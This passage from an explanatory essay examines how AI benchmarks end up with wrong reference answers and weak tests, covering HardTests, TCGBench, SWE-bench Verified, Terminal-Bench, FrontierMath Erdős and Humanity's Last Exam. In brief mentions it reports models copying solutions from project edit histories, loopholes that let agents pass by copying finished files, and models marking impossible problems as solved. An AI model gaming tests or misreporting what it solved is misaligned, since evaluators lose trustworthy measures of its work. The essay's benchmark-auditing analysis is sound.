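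Garg and colleagues then checked 100 random problems from each set by hand to see whether the solution and tests were correct and matched the problem's wording. Between 96% and 98% passed, leaving 18 faulty problems in 600, so the true fault rate is probably between 2% and 5%. They report that 28.2% of the problems in OpenCodeInstruct, an earlier model-written set without this feedback step, have solutions or tests that fail.

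### When the solution and tests share a misreading

Running the code can't reveal a mistake that affects the solution and the tests in the same way. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and its author overlooks the word "distinct" when writing both. For the list 5, 5, 3, the program returns 5 and the test's expected output is also 5, so the solution passes even though the correct answer is 3. The same kind of correlated error limits votes among models.

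One of Garg and colleagues' example problems has a related fault. It asks for a function that rotates a list to the right by a given number of steps, "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a threshold. But the list and the number of steps fully determine the result, which may break that condition. Rotating 1, 2, 3, 4 by one step gives 4, 1, 2, 3, whose first three numbers add up to 7. If the threshold is 5, the function could return an empty list, report an error or ignore the condition. If the author's program and tests both use an empty list, the program passes, but a solver that makes another reasonable choice fails.

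InfoSynth has a final step for such cases, in which the model compares each problem with its tests and adds to the problem any tested behaviour that a solver could not have guessed. This changes the question to fit the stored answer, which is a sensible repair when the answer was one of several defensible choices. On one of the MBPP-based sets, this step raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 58.3% to 70.1%, so at least some of its earlier failures came from requirements that the problems had not stated.

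Some of these hidden requirements may remain. GPT-4o had solved every problem in the final sets, judged by its own tests. Yet o4-mini, a later model that is much stronger at programming, passed only 48.5% of one LeetCode-based set even after the rewording. Garg and colleagues take such scores as evidence that their problems are hard, but it is odd for a stronger model to fail about half the problems a weaker one solved when the human check found 98% of that set correct. GPT-4o could revise its work after seeing the test results, which o4-mini could not, and GPT-4o would naturally satisfy any unstated assumptions it had put into the tests.

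### HardTests: outputs from programs known to be correct

A safer source of expected outputs is a program written by someone else. Programming contests offer many, because contestants' accepted solutions are usually public. But He, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *HARDTESTS* that the human-written tests are proprietary for 80% of problems. They therefore had GPT-4o write new test inputs and took the outputs from accepted human solutions.

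HardTests contains 47,136 problems. The first version of the paper reports generated tests for about 32,500 of them, and a revised version reports 26,600 after further filtering. The tests cost an average of 23 cents per problem.

For each problem, the model first writes a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. It then produces inputs in three ways:

- It writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
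- It writes a program that generates random inputs. If the answer is nearly always "yes" on random inputs, it writes separate generators for "yes" and "no" cases.
- It lists plausible but flawed approaches to the problem and writes a generator meant to make each one fail.

The last kind matters because many faulty programs work on ordinary inputs. HardTests gives the example of a program that processes a tree, a branching structure of connected points, and whose running time is proportional to the number of points multiplied by the tree's depth. A random tree with 100,000 points is only a few dozen levels deep, so the program finishes quickly. If each point has a single branch, the tree is 100,000 levels deep and the program needs about ten billion steps. A model can't reliably type out an input of that size, but it can write a short program that generates one.

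The system then runs up to eight accepted solutions on every input. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the outputs on which they agree. This resembles computing an answer key by two methods. It also protects against a misreading by the model that writes the inputs, because that model no longer supplies the answers. But the system discards the inputs on which the two solutions disagree, and some of these may be unusual cases that would expose a wrong submission.

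About a quarter of the problems (25.4%) accept more than one correct output, so comparing their text exactly would wrongly reject some submissions. For these problems, GPT-4o also writes a program that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. An error in that program can still make correct submissions fail.

### Precision and recall of a test set

He and colleagues treat a set of tests as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect, and they compare its verdicts with those of the official tests. They use two measures:

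- Precision is the share of programs passing the tests that are really correct.
- Recall is the share of correct programs that pass the tests.

Weak tests lower precision because they let wrong programs pass, and wrong expected outputs lower recall because they make correct programs fail. HardTests reports that, on programs written by language models, its tests had precision 11.3 points higher and recall 17.5 points higher than existing tests. For harder problems, precision was up to 40 points higher.

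These two measures also show how far the tests distort a score. Let A be the share of a model's programs that are really correct and M the share that pass. The programs that are both correct and passing make up A × recall of the total, and also M × precision. Setting these equal gives

M = A × recall / precision

If precision and recall are equal, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is right on average, even though some verdicts are wrong. Otherwise the score is too high or too low. The revised paper gives figures by difficulty on a seven-level scale, from which M/A can be calculated. TACO is an older test set whose inputs GPT-4o wrote directly.

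| Programs tested | Tests | Precision | Recall | Measured accuracy ÷ true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 3 | TACO | 53.8% | 65.5% | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 3 | HardTests | 70.8% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | TACO | 90.9% | 74.5% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | HardTests | 94.1% | 92.5% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 4 and above | TACO | 17.8% | 90.0% | 5.05 |
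| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, level 4 and above | HardTests | 55.9% | 95.0% | 1.70 |

At level 3, the TACO tests raise the small Qwen model's score by 22% and lower GPT-4o's by 18%, so the two models look much closer in accuracy than they are. With HardTests, both scores are within about 6% of their true values. On the hardest problems, the TACO tests overstate the small model's accuracy by a factor of five, and HardTests still overstates it by 70%. The small model solved very few of these problems, so the last two figures are rough.

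Precision depends on the programs as well as the tests. A weak model writes more wrong programs, so more of them pass the tests for every correct one. Precision also depends on how the programs fail. HardTests reports that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs were too slow, compared with 14.9% of people's, and large inputs are particularly good at catching slow programs. On human submissions, the new tests' precision averaged 79.1%, lower than TACO's 81.5%, although their recall was 12 points higher.

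He and colleagues also measured the effect of the deliberately difficult inputs. On the Qwen model's programs, the tests that GPT-4o wrote directly had an average precision of 42.4%. Adding the generated inputs raised precision to 79.2% and lowered recall by only 0.6 points. The extra tests therefore rejected few additional correct programs, probably because the expected outputs came from several accepted solutions.

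Better tests are also useful in training. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, rewarding it whenever its program passed all the tests. On 105 separate problems, its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8% after training with the HardTests tests, and to 57.1% with those from TACO. Its accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed with either set.

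### TCGBench: writing a test that exposes a bug

HardTests relies on a model's ability to predict how other programs might fail. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* with a benchmark called TCGBench. It has 208 problems, 129 from a Chinese school olympiad and 79 standard algorithm exercises. They are fairly easy because Cao and colleagues kept only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini solved on its first attempt, to make sure a model could understand a problem before asking it to write tests.

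In the first task, the model writes a program that generates valid inputs, usually of the largest size allowed. Cao and colleagues run the generator ten times and give each input to at least five correct human programs. The generator counts as valid if these programs always agree and none crashes or takes more than ten seconds. The check is practical but imperfect, since several programs can give the same output for an input that breaks the rules.

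In the second task, the model also receives a faulty human program and has to generate an input on which that program fails. All the faulty programs had passed at least 60% of the official tests. Six students with at least three years of contest experience did both tasks for comparison, with a limit of 15 minutes for each generator.

| Task | Best model on its first attempt | People |
|---|---|---|
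| Valid inputs, olympiad problems | 88.5% (o1) | 96.1% |
| Valid inputs, standard exercises | 91.1% (Claude 4) | 95.1% |
| Input that exposes the bug, olympiad problems | 66.7% (DeepSeek-R1) | 90.1% |
| Input that exposes the bug, standard exercises | 49.2% (o3-mini) | 82.1% |

Models were nearly as good as people at producing valid inputs but much worse at finding one that exposes a bug in a given program. Many of the bugs were easy for a person to find but depended on a detail in the problem. For example, one problem asks how many dates between two given dates read the same in both directions when written as eight digits. A faulty program always gave February 28 days, so it missed only one such date, 29 February 9220 (92200229).

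If a generator picks both dates at random from the years 1000 to 9999, about one range in six includes that day, so ten random tests would miss the bug about 18% of the time. Someone who notices the fixed 28 can catch the bug with just one test, using a range that starts and ends on that day.

For 66 of the faulty programs, Cao and colleagues explained the bug and how to construct an input that would expose it. With this help, o3-mini succeeded on its first attempt 83% of the time, and the other models also improved. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in understanding the bug, but even with the explanations, no model exposed every bug within ten attempts.

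Repeated attempts also helped GPT-4o a great deal. On the olympiad problems, 52.6% of its first attempts succeeded, but with ten attempts it succeeded at least once for 91.6% of the faulty programs. Someone who already has a wrong program can take advantage of repeated attempts, because running that program beside a correct one shows whether a test exposes the fault. A benchmark's author can't check tests this way for mistakes that future models will make and that no collected program contains.

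*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) also found a substantial gap between models and human experts. Qwen3-32B had the best overall score, 43.8%. It scored 52.2% on programs with wrong outputs but only 21.2% on programs that were too slow. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably write better tests.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct repairs

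Human-written tests can also be faulty, especially when a benchmark uses them for a purpose they weren't written for. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a real bug in an open-source project and has to fix the code. The tests come from the project's developers, who wrote them to check their own fix. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate.

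In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test, for instance, loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentions, so a correct repair without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

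These percentages amount to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was then 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered an option that the tests required from having seen the project's release notes, which is knowledge that raises a model's score without making it a better programmer.

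The audit could find only some of the faults because it began with problems that a model often failed. Tests that accept wrong repairs would mostly be among the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited it too, using automated screening, AI agents and human reviewers, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

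### Auditing Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a model

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Its creators spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and also had an agent look for ways to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes later checking the benchmark again with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model received each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered what the task asked for.

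The model gave 14 tasks a 3 and one task a 2. The blogger reviewed these 15 by hand and judged two to be false alarms. Another three required expertise the blogger lacked, which leaves ten confirmed.

In the lowest-rated task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The agent could read a folder containing copies of the finished files, and the tests checked only file contents. An agent could therefore pass by copying the finished files, without recovering or merging anything.

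In another task, the agent has to write a pattern that recognises internet addresses. The instructions rule out numbers with a leading zero, such as 07, but the reference solution wrongly accepts some of them. No test includes a leading zero, so an otherwise correct submission passes even if it makes the same mistake.

The false alarms were also about coverage. In one, the model missed that the tests for a chess task already included certain unusual cases. In the other, it objected that the tests accepted 90% accuracy, although the instructions set that threshold.

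This was a quick audit by one model. The blogger considered tasks rated 4 or 5 generally fine but did not measure how many faults the model had missed among them. The blogger also did not estimate how much the faults changed any agent's score, and disclosed a research fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of audit.

The benchmark's own team later found more faults. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re combined automated checks with a model acting as judge and found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). They repaired these tasks and tested 19 agents on the new version. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

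The rise in scores suggests that most of these faults had made tasks too hard to pass, whereas the blogger's audit had looked for tests that were too easy. According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), nine tasks depended on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task required a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. After the repairs, at least one agent solved every task.

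Users had reported many of the faults. The Chinese AI company Z.AI, which had produced its own corrected version of the benchmark, helped repair 11 tasks.

A later paper on the same work, also called *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), argues for checking benchmarks continuously and repairing faulty tasks. Earlier audits, including the one that produced SWE-bench Verified, were usually one-time checks that removed the faulty tasks they found. But frequent repairs make it harder to compare scores over time. A benchmark maintainer who commented on jonathanpgabor's post pointed out that rerunning old models is expensive and sometimes impossible, because companies withdraw them.

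Terminal-Bench has since adopted version numbers that show how much work each change requires. A change to the first number means everyone must rerun their agents, for example because a task has new instructions. A change to the second means only the tests are different, so existing results need regrading. A change to the third leaves old scores valid. Version 4.0, which repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, required new runs.

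## Engineering problems and Erdős problems: answers that are computed or formally checked

Most of the wrong reference answers described so far began with an author writing down an answer. Some benchmarks avoid this step by using a program. If the answer follows from the numbers in the problem, the program can compute it. If a proposed answer is easy to test, the program can check it against the problem's conditions, and the benchmark doesn't need a stored answer.

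### Computing the answer from the problem's numbers

A problem generator is a program that chooses the numbers, writes the problem and computes the answer. For the train problem, it would choose a distance and a time, put them into a fixed sentence and divide the distance by the time to get the speed. If someone changes the distance, the program recomputes the speed, so the answer can't be left over from an earlier version. But one bug can spoil many problems at once, as happened in the tax benchmark with the missing instruction.

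Yang and Wang built their engineering benchmark with such generators. It has 13 families of standard mechanics problems and five harder families that combine two kinds of behaviour, such as a steel beam that bends elastically and then deforms permanently. The harder part contains 25 ordinary problems and the 30 pairs of sound and impossible problems described earlier.

Two programs compute every answer by different methods. For the harder families, these are:

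| Problem | First method | Second method | What makes the flawed version impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam on three supports, one of which has sunk | Force method with collapse mechanisms | Stiffness method with linear programming | The load exceeds the collapse load |
| Beam on a bed that can push but not pull | Exact solution with a search for the contact zone | Step-by-step calculation along the beam | A gauge reading contradicts the beam's movement |
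| Curved strip that should snap from one shape to another | Sum of 2,000 buckling shapes | Finite elements, which divide the strip into small pieces | The strip is too shallow to snap |
| Turbine disk in a spin test | Formula with a search for the permanently deformed zone | Numerical integration through that zone | The speed exceeds the bursting speed |
| Disk fitted tightly onto a shaft | Standard formulas | Numerical solution for disk and shaft | The fit has come loose but the problem calls it tight |

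The benchmark keeps a problem only if the two programs agree to one part in a million on every number. If one program contained an algebra mistake or a bug, the other would almost never produce the same wrong number. But both programs start from the same physical equations, so their agreement can't reveal an error in those equations. If both had treated the bed under the beam as ordinary springs, which can pull as well as push, they would have agreed on a wrong answer, in which the beam never lifts off the bed.

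Yang and Wang therefore made 62 further checks with OpenSees, a program that other engineers wrote for simulating structures in earthquakes, and none failed. They required agreement within 0.1% to 0.2% for the two beam families but allowed 3% for the curved strip, because the reference programs use a simplified geometry and OpenSees does not. The strip checks covered the type of instability and the force that causes it, but not the other three numbers that solvers must give. The two disk families had no outside check.

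A researcher also has to describe the beam, the bed and the loads in OpenSees, so a misreading of the problem would carry over into the check. Checks need debugging too. Yang and Wang changed their OpenSees test code twice during the study, without changing any reference answer.

The models' answers are further evidence that the references are correct. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 each matched the reference on all 25 ordinary problems, which ask for five or six results apiece. If one of those references is wrong by more than the grading tolerance, both models made the same mistake.

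A problem can be faulty even when its reference answer is right. The six sound versions of the problem about a beam on a bed include a gauge reading, which in five of them equals one of the results the solver must calculate. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 got that result right in five of the six versions, but in none of the five ordinary problems from the same family. Comparing reference programs would not catch this flaw, because both programs compute the right number.

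### Filtering out fragile problems

The generators also discard problems that would be unfair or unreliable even with a correct answer. For the harder families, a problem must pass these tests as well as the comparison of the two programs:

- The worked solution gives the same numbers as the first program.
- The problem shows the kind of behaviour that the generator was supposed to produce, and is at least 5% away from the point where the behaviour changes.
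- Other reasonable readings of the wording change the answers by no more than a third of the grading tolerance.
- Every known textbook shortcut gets at least one number wrong by more than 10%.
- No answer is too sensitive to the given numbers. A small change in one of them may change an answer by at most 50 times as much, in percentage terms.

The sensitivity also sets the grading tolerance. A response normally has to be within 1% of the reference, but the tolerance is wider for sensitive answers. If changing an input by 1% changes the answer by 20%, the tolerance is 2%. Because sensitivity is limited to 50, the tolerance cannot exceed 5%, apart from a fixed allowance for quantities that can be close to zero.

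The shortcut test prevents a solver from getting credit for a method that happens to give nearly the right number. In a trial problem about the curved strip, one simplified method came within 0.3% of the correct force but was off by 68% on the bending moment at the clamp, so a benchmark that scored only the force would have accepted the method's answer.

The test for ambiguous wording is weaker, since it covers only the readings that the researchers thought of.

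### Agreement on an answer that does not exist

One of the impossible problems concerns a steel beam 7.8 metres long on a bed that can push but not pull. The heavier of its two loads is near the right end, so the left end rises by 3.49 millimetres. A gauge at the left end shows this rise in the sound version of the problem, but in the impossible version it shows that the end has sunk by 2.84 millimetres. Everything else is the same, so no beam can fit the impossible version.

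The three recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but still marked the original as solved. Eight of the 12 were about beams on a bed, and in all eight the model ignored the gauge and gave the answer to the sound version of the problem.

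On two of these problems, all three models gave the same numbers. A benchmark builder who compared only these models' final answers would have found unanimous agreement on questions that have no answer. The models could agree without sharing a misconception about mechanics because, as with the impossible quadrilateral in MathClean, ignoring the contradictory information leaves a problem with a single answer.

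Other impossible problems can be repaired in several plausible ways, so the answers differ. One problem is to find the bending moment that remains in a beam after it is loaded beyond the point of collapse and then unloaded. Opus 5 calculated the unloading from the greatest load the beam could carry and got 62.3 kilonewton-metres. The older Opus 4.8 used the impossible load in the same step and got 146.8. Here, comparing the answers would have revealed that something was wrong.

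Choosing more varied solvers also helps. All four OpenAI models in the study rejected every impossible version of the problem about a beam on a bed, so including any one of them would have broken the agreement. Reading the full replies would also have helped. In five of the 11 replies that answered a corrected problem, the warning about the flaw appeared only in the prose, where a program that collects only the structured answers can miss it.

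### Checking an object instead of comparing it with an answer

Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathConstruct*, collected 126 of these from mathematics competitions and wrote a checking program for each. One problem asks for a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. (The rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others by adding multiples of them.)

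One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are then zero and the others are positive. Expanding the square gives

(i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j²

so every row is a combination of just three: a row of ones, the row 1, 2, 3, …, 10 and the row 1, 4, 9, …, 100. The benchmark doesn't need to store this matrix. Its program checks the size, the diagonal, the other entries and the rank, and accepts any matrix that passes. A solver therefore can't lose the mark for finding a different valid answer.

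The checking program must itself match the problem. In this case it accepts any rank up to 3, although the problem asks for exactly 3. The difference turns out to be harmless. The top-left corner of any matrix that meets the other conditions has the form

```
0  a  b
c  0  d
e  f  0
```

where all the letters are positive. Its determinant is ade + bcf, which is also positive, so the rank can't be less than 3.

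Some problem statements still contain a stored answer. In 31 of the 126 problems, the original competition task was to find a largest or smallest possible value, which the author still has to know. For example, one problem is to arrange the numbers 1 to 16 on a 4 × 4 board so that there are exactly 25 paths of a certain kind, the smallest number possible. If the author had wrongly written 24, the problem would have had no solution and every model would have failed.

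To catch such mistakes, each author also wrote a program that produces valid solutions, and another member of the team reviewed the problem. The team then gave language models the solutions and confirmed that the models' replies passed the checks. Balunović and colleagues started with 158 problems and discarded 32 that they could not repair.

Checking programs are harder to write for research problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Epoch AI removed two of them in July 2026 because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, because the object that a problem asks for may not exist. A checker can confirm that an object works, but it gives no credit for a proof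 that none exists.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a proof replaces the reference answer

Most research questions ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* instead uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The benchmark has 68 statements based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of these problems, chose ones that seemed especially difficult and important.

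All of them were unsolved in August 2026, so nobody could have written a reference answer. A model earns a mark if it proves or disproves a statement within a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A program called Comparator checks that the model has proved exactly the stored statement or its negation, without added assumptions. It then runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks whether each step is valid.

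These precautions guard against failures that have occurred. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in earlier versions of Lean that let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but users of FrontierMath Erdős still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

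In the first benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Astra also disproved a third statement, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt turned out to have cost $405. They had run the model before OpenAI published its prices and had underestimated them by about half. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including solutions from outside the benchmark.

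### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematical language, which is called formalizing it. The translation may be wrong, and Lean can't check that the statement means what its author intended.

Take Legendre's conjecture, which says that there is always a prime number between the squares of two consecutive positive whole numbers. In Lean it could look like this:

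```
theorem prime_between_squares (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ n^2 < p ∧ p < (n + 1)^2
```

The first line introduces a positive natural number n. The second is the claim that some prime p lies between n² and (n + 1)².

If the translator leaves out the condition `0 < n`, the statement also covers n = 0, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. It then requires a prime between 0 and 1. None exists, so a model can disprove the statement with that one case. If the translator instead leaves out `p < (n + 1)^2`, the statement requires only a prime greater than n², which exists because there are infinitely many primes. In both cases Lean correctly accepts the model's argument, and the model gets a mark for a famous conjecture it has not settled.

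An accidentally false statement can lower or raise the score, depending on the benchmark's rules. If models can earn marks only by proving statements, they cannot solve a false one, and the score falls. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements on which two models had both scored zero, and one model then solved three of them and the other solved two. FrontierMath Erdős also accepts disproofs, so a model can earn the mark when a conjecture turns out to be false. But a model can then also raise its score by disproving a statement that is false only by mistake.

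Formalization mistakes often come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of formalized research problems maintained by Google DeepMind, gives the example of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a zero coefficient for every power above its highest. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the original definition.

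The mistake can also be in the problem before anyone translates it. One problem in ProverBench, a set of Lean problems, gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x

For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the original equation is 28 and the right side is 40. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula has x and u swapped and should begin with u + x√3. For n = 1, the corrected formula gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

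### How reliable the 68 statements are

Fifty of the statements in FrontierMath Erdős come from the Formal Conjectures library. AI formalized the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them against the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still warns that errors may remain, because the team are not Lean experts, and says they are seeking further expert review. A mathematician can spot a missing condition more easily than an error caused by Lean's unfamiliar rule about subtraction.

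The library's contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, and in 252 of these the mistake arose in translation. A later audit of a fixed set of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The rate may differ for the Erdős statements, because the audited set contained only solved problems and supporting results, and many of those were simple tests of definitions.

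Solvers can help to find these errors, but the warning sign in a formal statement is a proof that comes too easily, rather than a disagreement with a stored answer. The library's maintainers regularly run automated provers on their statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal translation errors.

By this test, the 68 statements look fairly good. Five models made 340 attempts in the first run, and only three produced an accepted proof or disproof, including the one over budget. A loophole as simple as n = 0 would probably have been found by several models. (A statement that differs from the original but is just as hard, or that can be neither proved nor disproved, would not show up in this way.)

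Asking a model to compare each statement with its source produces many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a set of problems with known faults. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right.

It can be hard to decide which problem a model's proof has solved. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a statement weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* instead reports that the statement mistakenly contained an extra assumption, which the proof did not use. The two accounts may refer to different faults.

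Adamczewski and Bloom examined another set of results, in which an AI system had settled nine formal statements from the library. These statements belonged to seven Erdős problems, only four of which were clearly solved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on how "density" is defined. The system had disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version remained open.

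### Where the remaining errors are

| Method | Errors it removes | Where errors can remain |
|---|---|---|
| One program computes the answer | Copying mistakes and answers left over from earlier versions | The program, its equations and the wording of the problem |
| Two programs compute the answer | Most calculation and programming mistakes as well | Equations that both programs share, and the wording |
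| A program checks an object | Wrong stored solutions, and rejection of valid alternatives | The conditions in the checker, and any stored best value |
| Lean checks a proof | Invalid steps in the solver's argument | The translation into Lean, the original problem and the checking software |

The remaining errors may be rarer, but each can have a large effect. If the two programs for one engineering family shared a wrong equation, all five of that family's ordinary problems, 20% of the total of 25, could have wrong references. One faulty statement in FrontierMath Erdős is 1.5% of the benchmark, but the best score in the first run was two out of 68, so a single easy loophole could have raised that score by half.

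## Humanity's Last Exam: how selecting hard questions selects wrong answers

Programs and formal proofs can replace the stored answer for only some kinds of problem. Most exam questions still need an expert who knows the answer, and to test current models, the expert has to find questions that those models fail. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known set built this way. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, released it in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects.

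Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if solvers disagreed with the author's answer, whereas MathDuels sends such a question to a verifier. A question with a wrong reference answer meets the Humanity's Last Exam condition almost automatically, because even a solver that answers correctly will disagree with the reference.

### Prizes, a model filter and a five-minute check

Experts submitted each question with an answer and a rationale, a short explanation of why the answer is right. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the exam's paper to everyone with an accepted question.

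Several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, attempted each question before it could go to reviewers. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but one model could succeed on a multiple-choice question, since it might have guessed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions passed the filter.

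Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed these questions in two rounds. Under their instructions, each question was supposed to have an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but the reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes. For comparison, the experts who checked FLAME's textbook questions spent about 24 minutes on each.

The organisers knew that errors would get through. After the release, Scale AI announced a bug bounty that paid people to report significant errors, and the organisers had students fully solve samples of the questions. The final version, from April 2025, removed the errors found so far and the questions that a web search could answer. Models scored about the same on this version as they had before.

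The prizes gave authors a reason to look for questions that models fail, and a question with a wrong reference answer serves that purpose as well as a difficult one. Even an honest author who tries ten ideas and submits the two that every model gets wrong will submit any idea they have misunderstood. Reviewers were supposed to keep such questions from winning prizes by judging quality, but they often had no time to find the mistake.

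### How the filter concentrates errors

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong reference answers. The filtering models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and never make the same mistake as an author. This removes 760 of the 950 sound questions, leaving 190. All 50 faulty questions remain, because no model's answer matches the reference. The filtered set has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong reference answers.

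The faulty share rises with better models. If they answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 sound questions survive the filter, and 51% of the filtered set is faulty.

In general, let w be the share of wrong references before filtering and a the chance that the filter removes a sound question. The reference error rate afterwards is

e = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

If a filter keeps only the questions that every model gets wrong, the ratio of faulty to sound questions grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the chance that at least one model answers a sound question correctly. The factor is 5 when a is 80% and 20 when a is 95%. Adding models to the filter raises a, which also raises the error rate.

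The formula assumes that models almost never reproduce a wrong reference. If they do so with probability s, the filter removes some faulty questions too, and the rate becomes

e = w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + (1 − w)(1 − a))

With w = 5%, a = 80% and s = 30%, the share of wrong reference answers after filtering is 16% instead of 21%. The filter raises this share whenever a is greater than s. For exact answers written by people, s should be small, but on multiple-choice questions a model can match a wrong reference by luck.

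The derivation holds whoever wrote the questions. Suppose a model writes problems and 10% of its references are wrong. If a builder keeps only the problems that other models fail, then with a = 80% and s = 0 the share of wrong references rises to 36%. The same selection rewards invalid problems in self-play training. However, models repeat each other's mistakes more often than a person's, so s will be higher for model-written problems, and the filter will discard some of the faulty ones as too easy.

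Filtering also makes the reviewers' task harder. To bring the error rate in the 240 surviving questions back down to 5%, they would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong references without rejecting any sound questions.

For the exam itself, about 19% of attempts passed the filter (13,000 of 70,000). If each attempt had been a separate question, the filter could have made wrong references up to 5.4 times as common, raising an error rate of 3% to 16%. This estimate is rough, because question writers could revise a question and try again, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. Retrying can also introduce errors, because a writer who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may stop at the first version that contains a mistake.

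### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, found some of the exam's questions puzzling when it tested its agents on them. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Experts in the two fields, helped by FutureHouse's research tools, compared the answers and rationales with published work. FutureHouse concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the questions had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers.

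It described the margin as a 95% confidence interval, which seems too narrow. A simple random sample would need about 580 questions to give that margin, more than the exam has in the two subjects combined. The 3.7 may be a standard error, which would make the 95% range about 22% to 36%.

FutureHouse blamed the selection method, arguing that requiring models to fail had encouraged "gotcha" questions that confused question writers and reviewers as well. One example asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. Predictions suggest it would be a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

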